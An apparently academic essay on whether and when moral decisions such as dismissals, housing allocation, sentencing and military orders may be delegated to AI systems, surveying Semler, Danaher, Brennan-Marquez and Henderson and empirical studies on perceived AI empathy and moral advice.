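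Much of their argument assumes just war theory, the traditional account of when and how people may fight. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a commentary on the paper, observes that many of its principles have equivalents in everyday life. If the assistant correctly chose Fabiana but did so because he disliked her accent, she would have a grievance. It is less obvious that she would have one if he applied the proper criteria carefully without feeling anything, since many people do their jobs well on days when they don't care.

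Real soldiers and managers often act for bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) makes this point against Purves and colleagues, arguing that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will only probably act for the right one. If only reasons matter, we should prefer the troops only when we imagine them as ideal. Similarly, the assistant may favour the colleague he has lunch with, which the AI system can't do.

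A system can treat people unfairly without having any motives. If it learned from the decisions of managers who held parental leave against employees, it may do the same. Nobody could accuse it of prejudice, but a new mother would lose her job just as she would under a prejudiced manager. The employer can't infer from a system's lack of motives that its choices are fair.

Another complaint is that the argument rules out too much. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) claims that almost every argument against these weapons also counts against self-driving cars. Purves and colleagues try to avoid this by saying that the benefits of self-driving cars come from making fewer practical mistakes, such as braking too late, and not from making better moral choices. On this view, the objection matters more when moral choices make up more of the job, so it would hardly affect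 a car but would affect a system that ranks homeless families all day.

They accept one odd result, which concerns a landmine that can tell soldiers from children. This mine is open to an objection that an ordinary one isn't, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. They add that people must weigh this objection against the lives the mine would spare. Surely almost anybody forced to pick would pick the mine that spares children. So even if the lack of right reasons matters, it seems to matter much less than a serious difference in accuracy.

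It is also hard to say what difference the reasons behind an act make to the person it affects. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant.

### Harm without wrongdoing

The philosopher Linda Eggert, whose work Semler discusses, starts with the person harmed. If Fabiana has a right not to be dismissed unfairly, somebody has a duty not to dismiss her unfairly. An AI system has no duties, so it can harm her without violating her right or wronging her. Being dismissed by mistake would then be bad luck, like being struck by lightning. Eggert calls this the bad luck approach and finds it unsatisfying, because whether a victim has been wronged should still depend on her rights when the harm is automated. She takes this as a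 reason to think that the moral rules for autonomous systems should differ from those for people. Semler draws the more radical conclusion that using such a system can itself be wrong.

Semler argues that if the assistant chooses Fabiana, a moral agent has acted, but if the system chooses her, it has merely behaved. By using the system, Camilla replaces what should have been a moral action with mere behaviour. To explain why this matters to Fabiana, Semler gives the example of Marcel, who falls and breaks his arm. If the wind knocked him over, he can't demand anything from it, but if an angry passer-by pushed him, he can demand an apology, compensation, and an acknowledgement that he didn't deserve it. Semler calls these demands a moral toolkit, which is useful only to people who can be wronged.

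Suppose Fabiana thinks the company should have dismissed her colleague instead. If the assistant made the choice, she can at least consider whether he wronged her. If the system made it, Semler says, she has no complaint at all, not just nobody to complain to. She would also have no complaint if the firm had gone bankrupt and everybody had lost their jobs, but then nobody would have singled her out. Camilla, by contrast, deliberately makes Fabiana redundant, in a way that leaves Fabiana unable to say that the choice wronged her.

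Some people might think Fabiana is better off. Marcel may well prefer the wind, since he breaks his arm either way but nobody insults him if the wind causes it. Semler replies that a right nobody could violate would be trivial, because nobody could respect it either. People who never made promises would never break any, but they and their friends would miss something valuable.

This can't be true of all rights. Good encryption makes it practically impossible for strangers to read your messages, but it doesn't make your right to privacy trivial. Encryption prevents the harm as well as the wrong, whereas the system might still dismiss someone by mistake, which would harm that person without wronging them. So Semler's reply is most convincing when a system still makes mistakes, and it applies to fewer people as the system improves. In Semler's own case the system makes no mistake, so Fabiana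 loses only the possibility of being wronged by the choice.

That may be worth something, but it is hard to believe it is worth 30 extra wrongful dismissals a year. Eggert considers a similar trade-off and thinks it would be fetishistic to accept more harm just to have somebody to hold to account for it.

### Who could have wronged Fabiana

Another answer to Semler is that Camilla wronged Fabiana by giving the decision to the system. Porter's doctoral thesis similarly treats autonomous systems as proxies and traces responsibility back to the people who chose to delegate to them. Semler replies that this misidentifies the wrong, because Fabiana's grievance is that she shouldn't have been the one to go. If Camilla's only offence was using an algorithm, Fabiana can complain about its use but not about being chosen. Semler thinks this remains true even if Camilla and the developers accept full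 responsibility for the result.

But people can have a duty to make something happen, and using a machine doesn't release them from it. Suppose a tenant sets up an automatic rent payment and the bank's software fails to send it. The landlord's complaint is that the tenant hasn't paid the rent, not that the tenant relied on software. Similarly, if the company owes it to Fabiana not to dismiss her without good grounds, and its grounds turn out to be bad, then it has wronged her by dismissing her.

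Semler could answer that Fabiana, unlike a landlord, is owed more than a result. Perhaps she is owed a judgement, meaning that someone should consider her and her colleague and decide between them. A machine that can't judge can't provide this, however good its results are. The disagreement is therefore about what the company owes her. Semler allows Camilla to ask the assistant, so the company needn't owe Fabiana a judgement from Camilla herself, but it might owe her one from somebody.

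Suppose a company making redundancies always dismisses whoever joined last. Camilla sees from two starting dates that Fabiana arrived two months after her colleague, and dismisses her. Nobody has compared their work or judged Fabiana individually. If everyone in her position is owed an individual judgement, this company wrongs everyone it makes redundant. Yet many employees and trade unions have preferred such rules because they leave managers so little to judge. One can think the rule is a bad way to choose without thinking that it makes Fabiana's rights meaningless. Semler's own remark about the coin similarly suggests that, if a coin may choose between two equally deserving employees, a person can lose her livelihood through mere behaviour without anybody disregarding her rights.

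Fabiana also still has plenty to complain about. Camilla may have misread the dates. The rule may be unfair to people who started work late because they were caring for a relative, or the managers who adopted it should perhaps have allowed exceptions. Each complaint is about her dismissal and is addressed to a particular person who could have acted differently.

The rule does have one important advantage over the AI system, because managers chose length of service as the grounds for dismissal and knew roughly what would follow. When Fabiana asks why she has to go, a manager can say, "Because we decided that length of service should count most", and try to defend that decision. With the system, perhaps nobody at the company chose the grounds. A manager may only be able to say that it rated her lower, and pass on an explanation that might not be the real reason.

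This difference depends on whether some person has adopted the grounds for the decision and will defend them. It isn't the difference between action and behaviour, because a computer could apply the seniority rule too. Camilla could adopt and defend the grounds even if she uses the system, by deciding beforehand what should count, reading the system's reasons alongside the two files, and dismissing Fabiana only if she would give those reasons as her own. That might take her half an hour instead of two days. If the reasons were bad, Fabiana could then say that Camilla had wronged her by accepting them.

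Signing the letter without reading the files wouldn't be enough. It could even be what philosophers call agency laundering, in which people use a complicated technology to hide their responsibility for a decision.

### What the delegator gives up

Semler's other argument concerns Camilla. In a thought experiment called Moral Shrinking, AI systems become so reliable that people hand over all their moral decisions. Hardly anyone acts morally any more, except in setting up the systems. Semler thinks this world would be worse than ours, even if people took full responsibility for everything the systems did, because moral action is valuable in itself. Similarly, someone who avoids all relationships will never suffer heartbreak but will miss an important part of life.

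People can shrink their moral lives by giving up important decisions as well as by giving up many small ones, though Semler doesn't think that doing more moral things is necessarily better. Camilla still makes a moral choice when she decides to use the system, but it is an easier one than choosing whom to dismiss. Semler adds that people who make fewer hard decisions may lose their moral skills and grow more distant from one another. There are also decisions that nobody should delegate even to another person, such as what to give a partner for a birthday.

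Moral Shrinking seems bleak, but Camilla's choice is a very small part of it. She would still have plenty of moral decisions to make after handing over this one, and she would give up just as much by asking the assistant to decide, though somebody would then still exercise moral judgement. The argument is therefore more useful to a company deciding whether to automate all its personnel decisions, or to a government considering the same for every public office, than to an executive with one decision to make.

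This argument is also awkward to offer the people affected. An employer that dismissed someone by mistake could hardly tell them that a machine would have decided correctly, but that making the decision had been good for the manager. If the system is more accurate, the delegator's moral life is a weak reason not to use it. But it could be a good reason to leave managers some of the difficult decisions that they make about as well as the system does.

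### Systems that do more than behave

Semler's argument depends on the premise that AI systems merely behave rather than act. Some people think a good enough simulation of agency would count as action. Semler replies that by this standard, actors would really commit the crimes they portray, and making a film would wrong a great many people.

The comparison with actors isn't quite fair, because a stabbing in a film injures nobody, whereas Fabiana really does lose her job. A functionalist also wouldn't say that an actor playing a murderer has the inner organisation of someone committing murder. Whether a system with the right organisation would really be acting is the same dispute as the one about storms and sums. Semler takes a functionalist approach too, so the reply has to rest on what present systems lack, not on their being artificial.

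Purves and colleagues think that autonomous weapons do more than behave, because they choose between targets. A bullet that could do so, they say, would be "a very different bullet indeed". Semler answers that a hurricane is much more complex than a gust of wind, but is no more an agent. Semler is right that complexity doesn't make something an agent, but current AI agents, unlike hurricanes, can try one route, find it blocked and look for another. Semler's better reply is that agency alone isn't enough. A dog is an agent, but it would still be wrong to let it choose which employees to dismiss.

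How much of the argument survives therefore depends on which capacities a system has:

| If the system has | then after a bad choice Fabiana could say | and Semler's argument |
|---|---|---|
| No mental states | "I was harmed, but the system did not wrong me" | applies in full |
| Intentions but no moral concepts, like an animal | "It did this to me, but it could not have known it was wrong" | applies with a small change: an action has replaced a moral action |
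| Intentions and moral concepts, but too little understanding to deserve blame | "It wronged me, but I cannot blame it" | applies in a weaker form |
| Everything that moral agency requires | "It wronged me and it is to blame" | no longer applies, though the role may require more than moral agency |

The sceptic would put present systems in the top row, and the functionalist might put the best agents near the third. Semler holds that a system either has enough of these capacities to be able to do wrong or it doesn't, so approximating them more closely doesn't gradually weaken the argument. A system that understood unfairness only in ordinary cases might be able to wrong some employees and not others, and Fabiana would have trouble finding out which group she was in.

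Camilla can't wait for philosophers to agree on the right row. Even if the system belonged in the third row, Fabiana couldn't get compensation from it, because it owns nothing, and an apology from something that isn't to blame might not be worth much to her. The company would have to provide both itself, just as it would if the system belonged in the top row.

### When delegation is permissible anyway

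Semler thinks people may let AI systems make moral decisions if little is at stake for the people affected and if delegating doesn't significantly shrink the delegator's moral life. For example, a calendar program that decides whose meeting comes first makes a slightly moral decision, and nobody objects. Semler thinks it is generally wrong to delegate decisions that are both difficult and important to the people affected. The stakes alone rule out leaving decisions to kill to autonomous weapons, and people would have to keep meaningful control over any such decision.

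People can also give up the opportunity to be wronged. Fabiana might prefer the AI system because she doesn't trust the assistant, or not care who decides as long as she is compensated for a mistake. Semler insists that this is up to her and not to Camilla. That is sensible but difficult to apply when a decision affects several people. Fabiana's colleague could lose his job through the same decision and might want a person to make it. In the housing office, 900 families would have to agree. Adding a consent box to the application form wouldn't solve this, because a family with nowhere to sleep would tick it even if they objected.

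The last exception is for tragic choices. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can resolve, so people do something regrettable whatever they choose. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, may have good grounds for treating the younger one. But the older patient still had a claim to treatment, and the doctor may be troubled by the choice for years.

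Danaher describes three ways in which people cope with such choices. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, they leave it to someone else, or they make it and live with the consequences. All three have drawbacks. Leaving the choice to a colleague, for instance, may only pass the burden on. A machine wouldn't feel that burden, so Danaher thinks that delegating to machines can sometimes be better than the alternatives, even if nobody is then fully responsible for the result. He doesn't always recommend it, and warns that some systems make the burden heavier. Whoever programs a car to hit one group of people instead of another, for example, has to make the choice deliberately and in advance.

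Semler accepts this exception assuming that such cases are rare, but Danaher thinks they are very common. He counts even a gift to a deworming charity in a poor country as a tragic choice, since the same money could have gone to homeless people nearby. If he is right, the exception might cover a large share of the difficult decisions that Semler wants people to keep making.

Delegating the decision also protects only the person who delegates it. A machine may spare the doctor some guilt, but it does nothing for the 80-year-old, who has lost whatever Fabiana lost when the system chose her. A hospital that justifies automating these decisions by saying they are tragic should have to show that patients also benefit, for example from faster or more consistent decisions.

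Camilla can't use this exception, because her case has a right answer that is just hard to find. The housing office has cases of both kinds. If two families have equally strong claims to the last flat, further thought won't show which of them should get it, and the office could let a lottery or the system decide. If one family's need is greater but it takes an hour with the files to see why, the caseworker has good reason to spend the hour, or at least to read the system's reasons and decide whether to endorse them.

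## Roles that call for feeling, relationships or equal standing

If the housing office's system became a moral agent, one that a family at the bottom of the list could blame for wronging them, would the caseworker still have a reason to object? *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler 2025) considers an artificial moral agent that has no felt experience, which Semler thinks moral agency does not require.

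Semler argues that we should be indifferent between conscious and non-conscious moral agents as decision-makers only when moral agency is all that matters, and that many roles call for more. This revises a view Semler calls Indifference, which holds that there is never a reason to prefer the conscious agent. Indifference is tempting because a hospital has no reason to prefer either of two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and at the moral judgements that go with it, so preferring a human doctor to an equally good artificial one might look like speciesism.

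### What an unfeeling agent would lack

Semler identifies two morally important differences between this artificial agent and a human one. One is moral status. Semler assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, so the artificial agent could wrong people but nobody could wrong it. A hospital could turn it down for a job just because it was artificial, without treating it unfairly. It would also have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a person's rights, unless other people's interests were at stake.

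The other difference is that the artificial agent would not feel emotions. It would know that broken promises upset people, but it would never feel upset or guilty itself. It could understand other people's feelings (cognitive empathy) but not share them (affective empathy).

Both differences limit the relationships people could have with the agent. It would be wrong for the agent to read your private messages, but not for you to read whatever it had stored. Unequal relationships can still be good, as those between adults and children often are, but they are a different kind of relationship from those between equals. An adult may sometimes confiscate a child's phone, but the child usually may not confiscate the adult's. Friendship and romance also require each side to feel something for the other. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, Ernie doesn't have the relationship he thinks he has.

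Bert is also lying, but an openly artificial companion doesn't have to. Many users of Replika, a chatbot marketed as a friend, know that it feels nothing and still describe a close relationship with it. Semler accepts that their feelings are real and that the chatbot may do them good, but compares the relationship to a fan's attachment to a celebrity.

The agent's lack of feeling also affects how people could hold it responsible. It could deserve blame, but it couldn't feel the guilt that people often want from a wrongdoer. And if nobody could wrong it, people could punish it in whatever way produced the best results, even for something it hadn't done, which would make punishment hard to tell apart from maintenance.

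### A mechanic, a commander, a juror and a doctor

Whether these limits matter depends on the role. In one of Semler's cases, Mel asks a mechanic to move her broken-down car up the queue because her cat is ill. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the claims of the other customers. Mel needs someone who will consider her reasons, and perhaps compensation if the mechanic treats her unfairly, but she doesn't need the mechanic to feel bad. Semler admits that a lonely customer might value the conversation, but doesn't think this requires a human mechanic. Responsiveness to moral reasons decides the case, and the artificial agent has that capacity.

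In another case, a military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks a human should decide, because the role requires the capacity to feel emotion. Soldiers and their commander need mutual trust and solidarity, and the commander should feel the weight of the decision before giving the order and have to live with it afterwards. If she carelessly sends Eleanor out without support, reprogramming her to do better next time isn't enough.

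Semler thinks we should always prefer human jurors to artificial ones, even though an artificial juror wouldn't be swayed by irrelevant feelings about the defendant or the victim. This is partly because an artificial juror couldn't form the right relationship with the defendant. Semler means a relationship between equal members of a moral community, who can blame one another and whose positions could be reversed. This differs from personal acquaintance, which courts normally treat as a reason to exclude a juror. The role therefore mostly requires equal standing, but it also requires some feeling, since convicting someone is also a way of blaming them. A jury as a whole feels nothing either, but Semler points out that its members do.

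Whether a doctor needs feelings depends on the treatment. For a single appointment or a screening, medical skill and moral agency may be enough, since the doctor mainly has to take complaints of pain seriously and respect a refusal. During a long illness, a patient may want a doctor who feels the gravity of the situation, even if the medical advice would be the same. Semler is open to letting the patient's preferences settle this. That seems right for a doctor but wouldn't work for a juror, because the victim and the public also have a stake in the trial.

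Like the dismissal case, all four cases assume that the human and the artificial agent are equally competent, so they can show that feeling matters but not how much. Semler claims only that we have a reason to prefer humans in certain roles, and leaves open whether anyone has a right to a human decision. Such a reason can decide between a human and an artificial agent that perform about equally well, but it probably can't justify choosing the human if many more people would die as a result.

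The argument also applies to existing systems. If even a real moral agent would be unsuitable for a role because it felt nothing, a language model that feels nothing is unsuitable for the same reason, however well it scores on tests.

### Judging as someone who could be judged

The idea that a juror's position should be reversible comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019). They observe that people usually defend human judges by pointing to mistakes that only a human would catch. They expect this defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that doesn't depend on accuracy. They propose that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A juror who looks at the defendant can think, "That could have been me." This makes the verdict a form of self-rule,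 which it would not be if it came from something that could never stand trial.

On this account, courts will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be defendants. A defendant has something to lose, so naming a machine on a charge sheet isn't enough to make it one. If Semler is right about moral status, an unfeeling agent has no interests that punishment could harm.

One might reply that role reversal is only a means to fair and careful judgment. People who may one day face a rule have a motive to make it fair and apply it with care. An artificial judge that was fair and careful without that motive might not need to be in the same position as the defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they care about who rules whom as well as the quality of the verdicts. A wise foreign king might govern a country better than its citizens do, but the citizens wouldn't be governing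 themselves.

A harder problem is how reversible the roles have to be. A seventy-year-old judge will never appear before a youth court, and a wealthy one is unlikely to be tried for stealing food. The caseworker in the housing office owns her home and may never need an emergency flat. She could still lose her job and her house, but the risk is much smaller for her than for the applicants. Many human judges therefore fail the test unless a remote possibility of reversal is enough, in which case role reversal doesn't guarantee much sympathy.

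Few people would call the housing office's old points formula undemocratic, even though it could never need housing either. Councillors who lived under the same rules had adopted it and could change it. This suggests that role reversal matters most when the decision-maker goes beyond the rules, as a jury does when it decides what counts as reasonable.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. A machine could shorten a sentence when a defendant was young or desperate, and the defendant would get out sooner. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez must therefore think that mercy is more than leniency, perhaps one fallible person sparing another. A prisoner might care far more about the shorter sentence, but a legal system that values mercy for what it expresses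 has a reason to leave some sentencing to people.

### Wanting somebody to feel guilty

Semler's commander should feel guilty partly because other people want her to. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that automation will often leave this wish unmet. When something terrible happens, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is rather than to what would deter others. As robots become more independent, they will cause more of the harm. But the robots won't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, because they couldn't reasonably have foreseen what the robots would do. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

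Insurance and strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, can compensate the victims, but they can't fill this gap because neither provides a culprit. One proposal is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who can be responsible for their troops' crimes. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Americans executed him after the Second World War for atrocities committed by troops he had allegedly lost contact with, and many people think he didn't deserve it.

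Danaher worries that people who can't find a guilty person may pick an innocent one, or lose respect for the law. He isn't arguing against robots, though, and he thinks the gap could also give opponents of retribution a chance to persuade people that punishment should aim at reducing harm.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, takes that last possibility further. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld argues that the anger behind such attacks evolved because punishing people had useful effects, so it is poor evidence that punishment is good apart from its effects. In his view, when nobody is to blame, people should learn to control the urge to punish, as they should an unconscious prejudice.

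If he is right, an army shouldn't keep human commanders just so that there is someone to punish. However, Eleanor's parents may want the commander to feel guilty, not out of revenge but because her guilt would show that she understood what their daughter's life was worth. Kraaijeveld's argument doesn't count against that wish. An artificial moral agent wouldn't satisfy it, even though the agent would deserve blame and so avoid Danaher's original problem.

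Companies may show that guilt doesn't have to be felt. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, imagine a chemical company, Acme, that learns it has probably polluted a river. Its board accepts that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, and gives money to environmental causes. If Acme does this because it accepts that it did wrong, and not just to protect its reputation, it has what Björnsson and Hess call the moral equivalent of guilt. That equivalent includes believing that one is to blame, focusing on the failure, accepting criticism, making amends and changing one's ways.

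They also consider the objection that guilt has to hurt. They suggest that pain matters in guilt because it disrupts the wrongdoer's life and the wrongdoer wants it to stop. A company whose new values conflict with its old habits is also in a disruptive state that it wants to end, and they think this state can satisfy people's indignation as well as pain can.

Semler agrees that a company or an artificial agent could have guilt in this functional sense, and that this would be enough for some purposes. But after an oil spill, people also want someone to feel terrible about it. Executives sometimes take responsibility in person so that the public can blame a human being. This seems to describe accurately what people want, though Kraaijeveld would ask whether they should want it.

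The comparison with companies also makes machines look slightly better than they are. When Acme apologises, some of its employees may feel ashamed, but an AI system has no members who could feel ashamed on its behalf. Present language models rarely have even functional guilt, because a correction seldom lasts beyond one conversation.

### Whether appearing to feel is enough

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks it is a mistake to ask what goes on inside a machine. People already judge one another by appearances, and even a court has to infer a defendant's intentions from how he appears. If a robot seemed as free, thoughtful and sorry as a human, he argues, people would be justified in treating it as responsible too. He calls this virtual responsibility, and it would bring virtual blame and perhaps virtual punishment. To be punished in this sense,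 the robot would only need to look unhappy. He didn't think any robot of the time was convincing enough, and said that until one was, people should blame the users and designers of robots.

Semler replies that appearances are a good guide to human feelings because we already know that other humans are conscious. We can't assume this about a machine, and in Semler's cases we know the machine feels nothing.

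We can test Coeckelbergh's view on a human being. Suppose Eleanor dies on the mission and her commander visits her parents. His voice shakes, he says how sorry he is, and they find some comfort in it. Later they learn that an old head injury left him unable to feel grief or guilt, and that he practises these visits in front of a mirror. Although the performance was perfect, many parents would now think less of it, because they had valued his shaking voice as a sign of real feeling.

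Coeckelbergh could say that what people know about a man is part of how he appears to them. But then a machine known to feel nothing doesn't appear to be sorry, and Coeckelbergh and Semler reach the same conclusion. Or he could say that only the performance counts, as it does in the theatre or in a computer game where players take revenge on characters they know to be software. That account fits games well, but the parents' situation isn't a game.

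His view is more useful when nobody knows whether a machine has feelings. If a future system behaves as though it has feelings, and researchers can't agree on what would settle the question, people will have to rely partly on appearances, as they do with animals. But manufacturers can design those appearances, and Danaher warns that a company might make its robots more humanlike so that customers blame the robot instead of the company.

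If the soldiers of the commander who can't feel guilt survive more often than anyone else's, it would be strange for the army to dismiss him because his apologies are hollow. He could plan the missions, and someone else could visit the parents of soldiers who die. Delegators can often divide a role in this way. In the housing office, a system could draft the ranking and a person could phone the families who get no offer.

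### How people respond to simulated empathy

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested whether people value empathy less when they think it comes from a machine. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies written by AI. Those who were told that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

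In one of the studies, 725 people each waited a minute while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote the reply. Those who believed a human had written it gave higher ratings, by 0.34 standard deviations according to Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. This means that a randomly chosen person from that group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with a different language model and 272 people, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47. The label makes a clear but modest difference, and people in Zhao's study still rated the replies as highly empathic when they thought a machine had written them.

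According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when a reply mainly showed understanding of the person's emotions. It mattered when the reply claimed to share those emotions or to care. A general prejudice against machines should lower the ratings of every kind of reply, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. People seem to accept that a machine can understand their grief but doubt that it can share it, which is close to Semler's distinction between cognitive and affective empathy.

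Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied conversations instead of single replies. In two randomised studies, 492 people chatted online with a partner using a text version of "Fast Friends", a procedure for making strangers feel close. When the conversation was emotionally engaging, people felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only if they believed the AI was human.

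In both sets of studies, simulated empathy worked best on people who were mistaken about its source. *Do people want empathy from AI?* describes a general pattern in which people like the messages but dislike that AI produced them.

These results are about brief contact with a stranger, so they don't show what happens to a patient who confides in a machine every night for a year. The evidence on longer use is mixed. Semler cites research in which AI companions improved people's well-being. Zhao mentions earlier work that linked using companions on the platform Character.AI to lower well-being, but this came from a survey, and unhappy people may simply use companions more. A hospital could test the effects of longer use by offering the service to a randomly chosen half of its patients and comparing the two groups after several months, including how often they still saw friends.

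### Comfort, deception and what may be missing

A man on dialysis who can't sleep might write to his hospital's chatbot most nights. He may well feel better for it, though only experiments can settle that. The psychologist Desmond Ong, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, points out that an AI will answer at two in the morning and stay for as long as he needs. Nurses can't do that for everyone, and people tend to feel more for their own family and friends than for strangers. However, to find out whether a chatbot is better than nothing, the hospital needs to compare patients who have one with patients who don't, because comparing replies with different labels can't show this.

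He might feel better because the hospital has misled him. Kleinert and colleagues' results give an operator an obvious motive to hide that he is talking to a chatbot. Even an openly labelled chatbot can mislead him by writing "My heart aches for you" if it feels nothing. It could instead write "That sounds frightening, especially at night", which doesn't claim any feeling. People value understanding from a machine almost as much as understanding from a person, so the hospital could probably remove the claims to share his feelings and keep most of the benefit.

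Even if nobody has misled him and he does feel better, something may still be missing. In the choice experiments that the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes, many people preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an immediate one from AI. Some even chose to wait for a human who would only read what they had written and not reply. They may have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which a chatbot can't provide however well it writes.

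Most people would rather not be in Ernie's position, even if Bert never gave himself away. If they are right, the man lacks something even if he never feels its absence, though someone who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter would disagree. It doesn't follow that the hospital should switch the chatbot off, because at two in the morning the alternative is probably nobody. But what he lacks is a reason for the hospital to keep the nurse's weekly visit even though his mood scores have improved.

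### If moral status does not require consciousness

Some philosophers reject an assumption behind Semler's claim that nobody could wrong an artificial agent. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of love, and so of moral concern, without being conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument from Rawls also allows for persons without feelings, and the abstract of the talk *On AI Personhood Without Sentience* claims that it will be possible to design such agents in the near term. Some Kantians would say that any moral agent must also be a moral patient.

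Semler notes that people who hold these views can still accept that the artificial agent lacks felt emotion. Their view therefore changes the verdict on some roles more than on others:

| Role | What decides it for Semler | If the agent has moral status but no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Responding to moral reasons | Still suitable |
| Commander | Felt trust, and guilt after a bad order | Still lacks both |
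| Juror | Equal standing, and a full part in blaming | Could have equal standing, but would not feel blame |
| Doctor at a single screening | Medical skill and responding to moral reasons | Still suitable |
| Doctor during a long illness | Felt concern, if the patient wants it | Still lacks it |

The juror's case changes most, because an agent with interests of its own would have something to lose in court. It might then meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition by being a possible defendant.

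But moral status would also create obligations towards the agent. Its owners could no longer punish it merely because punishment had good effects, reprogram it whenever it was inconvenient, or expect it to sacrifice itself to protect any minor right of a human. This would apply even to the mechanic's job, which seemed the easiest to hand over. Mel would still get her car back, but the garage would have to ask whether it was wronging the mechanic by owning it.

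## Effects on the people who delegate, and who answers for the result

People respond to a machine according to what they believe it is, and they may be wrong. They may follow a chatbot's moral advice, blame it when things go badly, or let it do something they would be ashamed to do themselves, even if it is no more a moral agent than the housing office's old points formula. Anyone who delegates to a system therefore has to consider how it changes the behaviour of the people around it and settle who will answer for the results.

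### Taking moral advice from a machine

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about whether some act was wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The readers didn't know this, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue, but not on compassion. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of the readers identified it more than half the time.

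The preference for GPT-4 was fairly modest. Out of ten pairs of answers, readers on average sided with GPT-4 on about two more than they did with the student. The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, and GPT-4's answers were somewhat longer than theirs. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They thought GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and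 about equally nuanced.

Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by giving GPT-4 only dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release. Members of the public preferred its advice to Appiah's about 60% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts this could easily be chance.

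These ratings show that people find the advice convincing, which helps to predict whether they will follow it, but not that the advice is right. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, an experiment from 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice under some wordings and against it under others. It can't have been right both times, but its advice still influenced people's judgements. The psychologist Maximilian Maier, whose team found that language models favour inaction even more strongly than people do, also says in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that compelling answers needn't be sound.

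People's stated views on taking moral advice from a machine are also a poor guide to what they will do. When Meincke and colleagues showed people only a dilemma, 72.6% wanted a human adviser. Among people who read both a human's and a machine's answer, 53.2% preferred the human's when the answers were labelled with their authors' names, and 46.3% did when they were not. The 72.6% is hard to compare with these figures because the first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The two later groups answered the same question, so the gap between them suggests that seeing the names made people somewhat more likely to prefer the human's answer.

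Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar prejudice using answers from older GPT-3.5 models. People agreed less with moral judgements when they believed a machine had made them, whether or not one had. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas they tended to prefer the machine's answers, often believing that a human had written them. A housing caseworker who says she would never let a chatbot tell her what is fair may still find its draft persuasive.

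### Seeing part of a moral agent

Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that people attribute partial moral agency to machines. Humanlike behaviour, some cultural settings and high-stakes contexts such as war encourage this. Researchers developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency only recently, so much of the evidence consists of indirect signs such as blame. But people can blame a machine without thinking it has done wrong, as when they swear at a printer.

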